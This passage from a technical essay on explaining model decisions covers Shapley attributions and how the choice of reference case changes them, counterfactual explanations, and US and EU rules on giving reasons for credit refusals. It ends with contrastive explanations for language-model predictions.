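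| Reference case (income, debt, years) | Reference score | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (40, 12, 3) | 59 | −20 | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Applicants just approved (32, 6, 3) | 61 | −4 | −18 | −10 | −32 |
| Herself last year (36, 4, 0) | 60 | −12 | −24 | +5 | −31 |

Her file, the formula and her score are the same in every row, but the main reason changes from income to debt. The contribution of her time in the job also changes sign, because one year is less than most applicants have but more than she had a year ago.

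The zero for debt in the top row means only that she owes as much as the average applicant. The formula still subtracts three points for every thousand of debt, and she could get the loan by paying off most of hers. The average applicant scores 59 and the pass mark is 60, so the lender would refuse the average applicant too. The numbers in the top row are therefore correct, but they explain why she scored 29 rather than 59, not why she was refused rather than approved.

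### Letting the person who asks choose

Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that the reference is part of the question, so the person who wants the explanation should choose it deliberately. In their procedure, the explainer first poses a contrastive question that determines the reference cases, then approximates the Shapley values against each case, and finally summarizes the results. If grading software gives a student's work a B+, for example, Merrick and Taly would compare it only with work that got an A−, the next grade up.

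They tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers from Lending Club, an online lender, will default. The model gave one high-income borrower a score of 0.28, which was bad enough for a refusal if the lender accepts only 15% of applications. Compared with all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each contributed 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed the most in both comparisons, 0.10 in the first and 0.11 in the second. So the better reference revealed three reasons that the default reference had hidden, but it didn't change the main one. This suggests that the choice of reference sometimes has a smaller effect than it did in the imaginary loan file.

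When the reference is a group, Merrick and Taly prove that the attribution against the group is the average of the attributions against its members, provided the program fills in missing values from a member regardless of the values already changed. Their example is a removal firm that hires only men who lift well. Of its applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who lift badly and 10% are women who lift badly. Being hired counts as 1 and being rejected as 0. When a man who lifts well is compared with one of the women, his sex and his lifting get ½ each, since neither alone would have got him hired. Compared with a man who lifts badly, his lifting gets 1 and his sex gets 0. Compared with another man who lifts well, both get 0. Weighted by each group's share of the applicants, the averages are 0.05 for his sex and 0.45 for his lifting.

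This lopsided result makes sense as a comparison with the other applicants. Nine in ten of them are men, so being a man hardly distinguishes him from them. Merrick and Taly consider the result counterintuitive because the hiring rule treats the two features alike, but it would mislead only someone who took it as a description of the rule.

Averages can also hide contributions that cancel out. In a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, one well-educated person got a surprisingly low prediction, and education contributed only −0.01 on average across the reference people. When Merrick and Taly grouped the reference people by the attributions they produced, education contributed +0.08 against a group with 28% of the people and −0.47 against one with 2%. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day contributed very little on average but made the largest contribution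 in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly advise checking the spread of contributions before relying on their average. They also advise reporting a margin of error, because an average over a small sample of reference cases can be unreliable.

Leaving the choice to the person who asks has practical problems. An applicant may not know what comparisons are possible, and a lender may not want to offer them all. If the lender chooses, it can pick a reference that suits it, such as the average applicant, compared with whom her debt did not lower her score. The lender could instead predict which comparison she has in mind, as Buçinca and colleagues did with exercises, but it should then tell her what it predicted.

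### The average output as a foil

Many attributions use the model's average output as the starting point. Kumar and colleagues describe these attributions as explaining why the output was f(x) rather than the average, and object that nobody may have expected the average. The average can even be an output that no real case has. Suppose that another lender's model scores half its applicants 0 and the other half 100. The average is 50, which no applicant has scored, and an applicant who scored 0 was probably hoping for 100.

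Using an average as the reference can also make an attribution uninformative. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each has an average of zero. Every feature then gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If three features have the values 10, 1 and 1, the output is 10 and each feature gets 3⅓. Choosing another reference solves the problem in this example. If all three features are 1 in the reference case, the feature with the value 10 gets the whole difference of 9 and the others get nothing.

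Their objection about action is harder to answer. A person who reads that a feature counted against her may assume that changing it would help. Suppose a removal firm hires only men who lift well. Compared with a man the firm hired, a woman who lifts badly gets −½ for her sex and −½ for her lifting, but learning to lift well wouldn't get her hired. A Shapley value averages the effect of changing a feature alone with the effects of changing it after other features have changed. Even with a well-chosen reference, it therefore can't be read as advice on what to change.

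The sign of a contribution can also mislead. In another of their examples, the output is 2 − (x − 1)², and both x and the output average 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x contributes +2. That person might conclude that a higher x would raise the output further, but the output peaks at x = 1, and raising x to 2 would lower it to 1.

### Similar people who got the other result

In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) try to make attributions more useful to people who want a different decision. They object to using one reference group for everybody, usually the whole training set or everyone in it who got the other result, because most people in either group may be very unlike the person asking. Their method, CF-SHAP, instead uses counterfactual cases, which are similar to the person's own but got the other decision. In their tests,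 they used the 100 nearest neighbours with that decision.

The loan example shows why the reference should be close to the applicant. Suppose all approved applicants have an average income of 60, a debt of 5 and eight years in their jobs, which gives a score of 145. Against that reference, the applicant's income contributes −60, her debt −21 and her time in the job −35. Income is again the main reason, because many approved applicants are much richer than she is. Those just above the pass mark are more like her, and compared with them she falls short mainly on debt.

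CF-SHAP also reports a direction for each feature, based on whether the average of the reference cases is above or below the person's own value. The applicant would learn that the nearest approved people had, on average, higher incomes, lower debts and more years in their jobs. A Shapley value alone doesn't tell her this, but the average can be misleading. If some of the nearest approved people have much higher values than she does and others have much lower ones, their average may be close to her own value and the direction close to arbitrary.

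Albini and colleagues report that CF-SHAP did better than other attributions on three public datasets. They measured how well each attribution suggested changes that would overturn a decision, using a score they designed themselves. Since CF-SHAP was built for that purpose, the result supports using it for people who want a decision reversed, but it doesn't show that nearby cases are the best reference for everyone. A developer checking what the model does across all applicants may well prefer the whole training set as the reference.

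### Filling in absent features

When the reference is a group, a program also needs a rule for which members can supply the values that have not yet changed to the applicant's. Independent filling-in, also called marginal or interventional, draws these values from any member of the group. Conditional filling-in draws them only from members who match the applicant on the features that have already changed.

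Independent and conditional filling-in give the same results if the features are statistically independent, but features of people rarely are. Suppose the removal firm changes its rule to hire every man and no women. The applicants are the same as before, so the average output is 0.9. For a man who lifts well, independent filling-in gives his sex 0.10 and his lifting nothing, which is correct because the rule ignores lifting. Conditional filling-in gives each feature 0.05. Everyone in the data who lifts well is a man, so conditioning on his lifting raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, and the method attributes part of that rise to lifting. A reader would conclude that the rule was based half on ability, although it was based entirely on sex.

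Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression fitted to data on 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten variables, but conditional filling-in also gave credit to the other seven, while a Shapley value with a single reference case gave them none. Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that if each of a person's values is unique in the data, any one of them identifies that person's record, and conditional filling-in gives every feature the same share of the credit.

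Some researchers want a method that credits features the model never uses, for example to detect redlining, where a lender treats people differently according to their neighbourhood, which can stand in for race. Kumar and colleagues describe the view that a feature has influence if the other features carry the same information, and conditional filling-in fits that view. But its results depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each of which is +1 or −1 equally often. When both are +1, each gets ½. If the analyst adds an exact copy of the second feature to the list, the first feature's share rises to ⅔, and the second and its copy get ⅙ each. Two people auditing the model for fairness could therefore report different results even though its outputs haven't changed.

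Independent filling-in avoids this but creates combinations that don't occur in real life. If a lender's model also used age, the program might test a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model learned nothing about such people in training, so its output for them is unreliable, yet it affects the explanation. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial combinations, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

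Kumar and colleagues call the choice between independent and conditional filling-in a catch-22. Sarpong and Commey report that specialists are divided, with some recommending independent filling-in for almost every purpose and others warning that it exaggerates the contributions of closely correlated features. The choice is easier if we ask what the reader wants to know. Independent filling-in suits the applicant, who wants to know what the lender's formula did with her figures. Conditional filling-in suits someone who wants to know how much a feature reveals about the likely output, such as an auditor looking for stand-ins for race. But the auditor shouldn't report on that basis that the model used the feature. If the reference is a single case, such as the applicant a year ago, that case supplies all the missing values and there is nothing to match, though some of the mixtures may still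 be unrealistic.

### Zeros and black images

Many programs use a reference case in which every feature is zero. For the loan applicant, this means comparing her with someone who has no income, no debt and no time in the job, and who scores 0. Her income then contributes +60, her debt −36 and her time in the job +5. These add up to 29, the difference between the two scores, but they explain why she scored higher than that person, when she asked why she was refused.

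For images, an all-zero reference is usually black. Both methods give no credit to a feature whose value is the same in the reference case, so a black pixel gets none however much the classifier relies on it. If the picture shows a black spider on a white wall, the spider's pixels get zero and the wall gets all the credit, which might suggest that the classifier ignores the spider. With a white reference, the wall would get zero instead. Sarpong and Commey warn that using a zero reference confuses a feature's importance to the model with its difference from zero.

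The average isn't always a safer reference. The average picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, is a uniform grey that hardly resembles any of them. A blurred copy of the picture being explained keeps its overall colours but removes the detail, so it suits a question about what the detail contributed. Values drawn at random can be worse than either. For the income model, Merrick and Taly drew reference values uniformly at random from each feature's whole range. Nearly every reference person then had capital gains, though more than 90% of the people in the data had none. For one person with no capital gains, that feature contributed −0.79, while no other feature contributed more than 0.04 in either direction.

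Preparing the data can also change the reference without anyone noticing. Analysts often rescale each feature so that its average is zero, which makes a reference of all zeros the average case. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that some methods have a built-in reference that users cannot set. The simplest of these multiplies each input by the model's rate of change at that input, which amounts to a comparison with all zeros. The same program can therefore explain one contrast when run on raw data and another when run on rescaled data.

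### Is dependence on the reference a defect?

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that two methods can disagree without either being wrong, in reply to the possible objection that we learn little about the model from a result that changes with a software setting. In their view, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same reference and other settings.

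A climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023), which Higgs and colleagues review, supports this reply. A network estimated the average global temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. With a reference of zero, the attribution explained why the network's answer was 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and the tropics and subtropics stood out. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the reference, it explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and the main contributions came from land and mid-latitude oceans. With a map for 2025, it explained a difference of only 0.3°C, and the contributions were small. A climate scientist would expect these answers to differ.

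Higgs and colleagues tested the point on Lorenz-63, a system of three equations that meteorologists use as a simple model of chaos. They trained a network to forecast the system a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly, and applied seven explanation methods to the network. The methods belonged to three families: some measured only how sensitive the forecast was to each variable, some had a built-in reference, and some let the user choose one. Because the true equations are known, the researchers could also calculate an exact counterpart for each family from them. The methods' results fell into the same three groups. For the two families with references, excluding one unusual method, the sizes of the contributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the counterpart for their own family and only 0.19 to 0.33 with the counterpart for the other.

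Some of that agreement is built in, since each counterpart uses the same formula as one of the methods it is meant to check. The counterparts also give different contributions for the same state of the system, which is more telling because they don't use the network and so contain none of its errors. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from the methods answering different questions. An explanation can still be wrong about the world, however. The network's explanations agreed least with the physics in the regions where its forecasts were best, so accurate forecasts did not show that it had learned the right relationships.

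The defence works well for the reference case, because changing the reference changes the foil, and people can say which foil they mean. It is weaker for some other settings. For example, a model might multiply one feature by the square of another. If we compare a case where both features are 1 with a case where both are 0, the Shapley value gives each feature ½, while integrated gradients gives ⅓ to the first and ⅔ to the squared one. Both methods use the same fact and foil, and no question an ordinary person might ask would settle which division is right. Nor would such a question settle whether to use 100 nearest neighbours or 50. If the main reason changes with a setting like that, the explainer has no good ground for calling it the main reason.

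So an attribution can properly depend on the reference case when the reference fits the question and the reader knows what it is. This dependence becomes a defect when a default sets the reference and nobody mentions it, which may happen often. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of data scientists using SHAP in which many did not accurately understand what its values represented but used them to judge whether a model was ready for use.

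The 2026 papers recommend similar remedies. Higgs and colleagues say that the question should determine the reference, and that researchers should report the reference with every attribution. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions, based on the principle that a ranking or heat map should come with the assumptions behind it. These include the reference, how the program fills in absent features, and the path it follows from the reference to the case. For some methods, they also include how the method randomly alters the input or the rule it uses to pass credit back through a network's layers. Sarpong and Commey also endorse Sundararajan and Najmi's advice that anyone who presents Shapley values should name the version they computed.

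Most of this is too technical for a letter to the applicant, but the lender can explain the reference. It can write that the people it narrowly approved had, on average, an income of 32, a debt of 6 and three years in their jobs, and that compared with them, her debt took 18 points off her score. An auditor needs the other settings too. If two attributions of the same refusal disagree, the auditor should rerun both methods with the same reference and the same way of filling in absent features before concluding that either is wrong.

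## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The loan applicant lost 18 points on her debt compared with people the lender only just approved. That helps to explain the refusal, but it doesn't tell her how much debt she would have to pay off to get the loan. A counterfactual explanation can give her that amount. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose that organisations give people such an explanation for every automated decision about them, favourable or not. In their example, a lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They argue that such a statement can help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and that the lender can provide it without explaining how its model works.

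But the applicant could have reached 60 with an income of 45.5, a debt of 1.67 or 7.2 years in her job, and each suggests a different reason for the refusal. Wachter and colleagues consider the smallest change ideal, so the lender needs a way to compare a rise in income with a fall in debt.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues state the search as an optimisation problem:

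minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's file, x′ is an imaginary file, f is the model and y′ is the score she wants, 60. The function d measures the distance between the two files. The squared term is zero if the imaginary file scores 60 and grows as its score moves further from that. λ sets how much weight the squared term gets. A program starts with a small λ, finds the x′ that makes the total smallest, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

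Searching for a counterfactual is like training a network, except that the program adjusts the data and keeps the weights fixed. Wachter and colleagues found that any method that could train the model seemed to work equally well for finding counterfactuals. The search can get stuck at a poor answer, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

For the distance, they suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's spread in the data and adding up the results:

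d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of people's values from the median value. If five applicants have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100, the median is 40, the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 60, and the median of those is 10. The standard deviation is about 28, mostly because of the one high earner. If that applicant earned 1,000 instead of 100, the standard deviation would be far larger but the MAD would still be 10.

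Suppose two lenders use the same formula and pass mark but have different customers. The spreads of income, debt and years in the job are 15, 4 and 5 at the first lender, and 10, 8 and 2 at the second.

| Change that reaches 60 | Distance at the first lender | Distance at the second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 15.5 | 1.03 | 1.55 |
| Debt down by 10.33 | 2.58 | 1.29 |
| Years in job up by 6.2 | 1.24 | 3.10 |

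The first lender would tell the applicant that she needed a higher income, and the second that she needed lower debt. Her file and the formula are the same in both cases. The reasons differ only because each lender's distance measure depends on how much its other customers vary.

At the first lender, setting λ to 0.001 gives an imaginary file with an income of 37.2 and a score of 43.3. The income and score rise to 44.7 and 58.3 when λ is 0.01, and to 45.4 and 59.8 when it is 0.1. Debt and time in the job don't change, because raising income adds the most points for a given distance. With a weighted-sum model, this distance measure nearly always leads to a change in just one feature.

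Other measures give the lender more reasons to report. If the program squares the changes before adding them up and doesn't scale them, the nearest file that reaches 60 has about 1.6 more income, 2.4 less debt and 4.1 more years in the job. That gives three reasons instead of one, because squaring makes one large change add more to the total than several small ones.

Wachter and colleagues show the effect on real data with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT). They asked what would have to be different for a student to get an average prediction. The table gives the answers for two students with below-average predictions, under three distance measures.

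| | Actual GPA, LSAT and race | Squared changes, unscaled | Squared changes, scaled | Absolute changes, scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One student | 3.3, 28.0, black | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| Another student | 2.7, 18.3, white | 8.4, 20.6, white | 2.9, 34.1, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

American grade averages normally stop at 4, so nobody could achieve the 5.3 or the 8.4. The unscaled measure counts one point of GPA the same as one point on the exam, although GPAs vary much less. It therefore puts most of the change into GPA. Scaling by the standard deviation removes the impossible grades, and the MAD version does not change GPA at all.

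Every counterfactual for the black student changes the student's race to white, so the network's prediction for that student depends on race. The counterfactuals for the white student leave race unchanged, but this does not show that race was irrelevant to the prediction. Wachter and colleagues stress this asymmetry, which arises because a counterfactual reports only some of the facts a decision depends on.

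### Few, plausible and feasible changes

Even at a short distance, an explanation is useful only if the person can understand it, so Wachter and colleagues prefer a distance measure that changes few features. They tried it on a network that estimates diabetes risk for women of Pima heritage from eight variables, such as age and blood glucose. The explanations typically changed only one or two variables. One woman, for example, would have had a score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3.

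The imaginary file should also be one a real person could have. In the first attempt on the law students' data, the search gave race values such as −0.3, although the data contained only 0 for white and 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the nearer result. For the diabetes data, they kept each variable within the range seen in training. But limits on single variables don't exclude impossible combinations, like the 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

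The applicant may not be able to match even a realistic file. She could stay in her job until she has been there 7.2 years, but she probably wants the loan sooner. Wachter and colleagues accept that the best counterfactual depends on whether the person can change the variable and how likely the change is in practice. Some later methods therefore search only among possible changes, which excludes lowering a person's age.

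These requirements can conflict with each other and with the aim of finding the smallest change. A single large change is easier to describe than three small ones but may be harder to make. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals in many cases. In the loan example, the lender could list all three changes in a short letter and would not need to choose a distance measure. A lender whose model has 100 features could not list every possible change and would again have to choose.

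### Features and actions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses counterfactuals together with the lists of reasons that American lenders have to give, since both mention only a few features. It argues that such explanations are useful only under certain easily overlooked assumptions. One is that a change to a feature corresponds to an action a person can take.

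Suppose the loan applicant reads that an income of 45.5 would have been enough and finds a new job at that salary. Her time in the job falls to zero, so she scores 91 − 36 + 0 = 55 and the lender refuses her again. She would have needed an income of 48 in the new job. If she instead stays in her current job for two more years and her debt doesn't change, an income of 40.5 will be enough. The original statement was true only if everything else in her file stayed the same, and a letter that mentions only income gives her no reason to think that changing jobs could count against her.

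Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as if they were independent. They defend it partly by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. If the applicant owes 1,200 but someone typed 12,000, she will notice the error when she reads that she needed a debt below 1,670, without needing to know how debt affects anything else in her life. They also argue that it would be extremely hard for organisations to build accurate models of how people's circumstances affect each other and then explain those models to the public.

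This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check or contest a decision. It is weaker when the lender offers them as advice, though the lender can improve that advice without a full causal model. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the effect of changing income and career together. The lender could then tell the applicant what salary she would need if she changed jobs and what she would need if she stayed, which is closer to the choices she faces.

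Barocas and colleagues also object to measuring distance by the spread of the training data. Another year in the job might be equivalent to an extra $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither figure has much to do with how hard the change would be for a particular applicant. They suggest measuring how much money, effort or time the change would take, but this differs between people. Someone with a standing offer from a better employer can raise her income in a month, while someone caring for a sick parent may not be able to raise it.

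An applicant also has aims besides getting a loan. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a person considering a job with better health insurance. Advice to stay in her current job for the sake of her credit score could help her application but leave her worse off overall. A higher income would help her in many ways, so she may sensibly prefer to work on that even if the model would make reducing her debt an easier way to get approved.

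### Changes in the model and other outcomes

The applicant may take years to act on an explanation, and lenders routinely retrain their models. If this lender raised its pass mark to 65, she could follow its letter exactly and still fail. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the lender would have to approve anyone who made the stated change. That would protect her if the model were retrained, but the promise would need an end date and a rule about what else in her file may change in the meantime.

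A partial change may also do harm. In the loan formula, more income always raises the score and more debt always lowers it, so any move in the right direction helps the applicant, even if she falls short. Barocas and colleagues point out that this isn't true of every model. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so an applicant who aimed for three years but waited too long could miss the favourable range. Developers can prevent this by forcing a model to respond to each feature in only one direction.

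A lending decision can also have more than two outcomes. Suppose the lender charges a high interest rate to people who score from 60 to 79 and a lower one to people who score 80 or more. Paying her debt down to 1.67 would get the applicant the expensive loan. Paying it off would raise her score only to 65, so she could not get the cheaper loan by reducing debt alone. She would need an income of 55.5, or some combination of changes, to get that one. A lender that reported only the change in debt would be choosing the expensive loan as the foil without telling her.

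### What the explanation hides and who chooses it

Counterfactuals chosen for easy changes tend to leave out things a person can't change. Suppose another lender's model takes 20 points off for living in a certain neighbourhood. A resident who misses the pass mark by 10 points might learn only that she needed another 5,000 of income, even though the lender would have approved her at her current income if she lived elsewhere. Barocas and colleagues worry that such an explanation could hide discrimination and persuade people that they controlled the result.

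They connect this to a difference in purpose. Someone who wants a loan next time needs to know what she can change, while someone who wants to know if the lender treated her fairly needs to know what counted against her, and the most important feature to mention may be one she can't change. Wachter and colleagues doubt that any explanation of individual decisions is a good tool for finding systematic bias, and think that statistical analysis of many decisions is generally better. That is sensible advice for a regulator, but a refused applicant can't see other people's files, and her own letter may be her only evidence that she should complain.

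A lender could choose a better explanation if it knew more about the applicant, including her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy. People give their lawyers private information and follow advice they can't fully assess, but a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interests and a lender does not. A lender could choose the explanation for its own benefit, for example by describing the route to the interest rate that earns it the most.

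Offering several counterfactuals, or a website where people can try out changes, leaves more of the choice to the applicant, but each answer reveals something about the model. In the loan example, if the lender gives the three exact changes of 15.5, 10.33 and 6.2, and the applicant knows that the score is a weighted sum, she can divide the 31 points she was short by each change and recover the weights of 2, 3 and 5. Even if she doesn't know how many points she was short, she can work out the ratios between the weights, which are enough to predict the lender's decision for anyone. A more complicated model would take more queries, but a company that wants to keep its model secret still has a reason to limit the answers.

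Barocas and colleagues recommend that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that the law should require this. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to explain decisions in the recipient's interests. They argue from examples and reasoning, not from data about what applicants do with explanations, and they call for research on that. The examples show that a true counterfactual can be bad advice, but not how often it is.

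### Principal reasons in American credit law

American lenders had to select reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, an anti-discrimination law, and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to state the principal reasons. According to Barocas and colleagues, the legislative history shows that Congress also wanted consumers to learn where their credit was deficient. Under the regulation, as reproduced in the BankersOnline post *Reg B adverse action*, it is not enough to tell an applicant that she failed to reach the pass mark.

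Neither the Act nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. The Federal Reserve's official commentary describes two methods that a lender with a scoring system can use to identify the principal reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either.

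With the imaginary averages used earlier for the two groups, the first method makes debt the main reason. The second makes income the main reason and does not count debt as a reason. The applicant's time in her job comes second under both methods. A lender may use either method under the commentary, so it can choose whether she hears about her debt by choosing the comparison. The commentary does not require the lender to tell her which method it used.

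Barocas and colleagues observe that both methods pick out the applicant's greatest weaknesses, whereas a counterfactual may pick out a near miss. Neither method searches for the smallest change that would have got her the loan. The first lender's counterfactual about income happens to agree with the comparison with all applicants, and the second lender's counterfactual about debt agrees with the comparison with those just approved. But a single counterfactual may not be enough, because under the commentary a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, and her time in the job might well qualify under either method.

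The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining that the period was too short, and the commentary does not require it to tell the applicant how much more income she needed. If the model favours medium values, she might not be able to tell from such a phrase whether her value was too high or too low.

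Other comments require the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even factors such as the age of the applicant's car, whose connection to credit may not be clear to her. If a lender uses both a scoring system and a loan officer's judgment, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. So if she had scored 62 and a loan officer had then turned her down, the lender could not give her score as a reason. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the person. That list doesn't replace the reasons for the refusal, since a credit bureau's score may be only one part of the decision.

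The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, specifically addressed complex algorithms in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the circular told lenders that they may not use such algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a later circular, on the use of the bureau's sample forms for giving reasons, among the other withdrawn documents.

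The underlying duty remains after the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. According to the summary in NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau did not question the content of the documents it withdrew. The bureau then amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule ended liability under the regulation for policies that are discriminatory only in their effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted lending programs for particular groups. The amended commentary still includes the comments on choosing reasons described above.

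### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. Other lawyers disagreed, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the GDPR does contain such a right. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

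An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that the woman being scored should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. All of this together comes close to a complete description of the calculation.

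The Court of Justice took a different view of what the applicant needed. It interpreted Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, which rules out both a complex mathematical formula and a detailed account of every step. The complexity of the model does not excuse the company from explaining it. The ruling leaves open whether a formula as short as the loan formula would be acceptable. Even if it were, the applicant would still have to work out what it meant for her.

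The Court also suggested something close to a counterfactual explanation. It said that, for profiling of this kind, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This supports the proposal by Wachter and colleagues, although the Court did not require such an explanation. It did not specify which variations to report or how to measure their size, so the two lenders with different customers might give different reasons and both satisfy this part of the ruling. However, the explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used. A letter that mentioned only the loan applicant's income would probably fail that test, because the lender also used her debt and her time in the job.

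The word "actually" also matters. The Court held that if the agency's real assessment differed from the score it had sent the woman, it had to explain how it reached the real one. By the same reasoning, a lender may not meet its duty to explain a decision if it uses a simplified imitation of its model that reaches the same result in a different way.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court decided that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The company therefore doesn't make the final decision about what to withhold, although the conflict that Barocas and colleagues describe between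 a useful explanation and a secret model remains.

This right covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also covers some decisions in which a person takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the article's starting date, but the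 EU has since changed the timetable for high-risk systems, so the current text may give a different date.

If a loan officer read the applicant's score of 29 and then refused her, she could use Article 86 to ask how much the score had influenced him. The question is useful because an officer who merely confirmed the model's result would owe her a different explanation from one who reached the same decision independently. Article 86's phrase "main elements", like Regulation B's "principal reasons", allows the lender to select what to include in the explanation, but the article does not specify a comparison for deciding which elements are the main ones.

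## Choosing the comparison when explaining language models

A lender's model usually has two outcomes, so an applicant who asks why it refused her is probably comparing refusal with approval. A language model picks each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and any word it didn't pick could be the foil. Researchers who study a language model's internals also have to choose a second comparison, either with another prompt or with an altered copy of the network. The foil and the second comparison both affect which parts of the network seem to matter.

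### Why this word rather than that one?

Given a text, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word that could come next. (Strictly, it scores tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(a) = e^logit(a) / Σ e^logit(w)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so a change in any word's logit changes every probability. A full answer to "why this word?" would therefore have to cover tens of thousands of logits. But if we divide one word's probability by another's, the sum cancels:

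P(a) / P(b) = e^(logit(a) − logit(b))

"Why a rather than b?" is a question about two logits. If the logit of "Mary" is 3.5 higher than that of "John", "Mary" is about 33 times as likely as "John", regardless of the other words' logits.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives most of the credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit just as well. An attribution that explains why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying" gives credit to "dog", and one that compares "barking" with "walking" gives credit to "stop".

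One of their methods, contrastive erasure, removes an input word and subtracts the fall in the foil's score from the fall in the predicted word's score. Here is an example with made-up scores:

| Word erased | barking | crying | walking | Credit for "barking" alone | Rather than "crying" | Rather than "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 11 | | | |
| stop | 10 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
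| dog | 8 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| from | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

"From" adds 7 to the scores of all three verbs, so it gets the most credit when "barking" is explained alone and none when "barking" is compared with either of the other verbs. The method still needs a reference case for the input. Yin and Neubig erase a word by setting the numbers that represent it to zero, which has the same drawbacks as using a black image as the reference.

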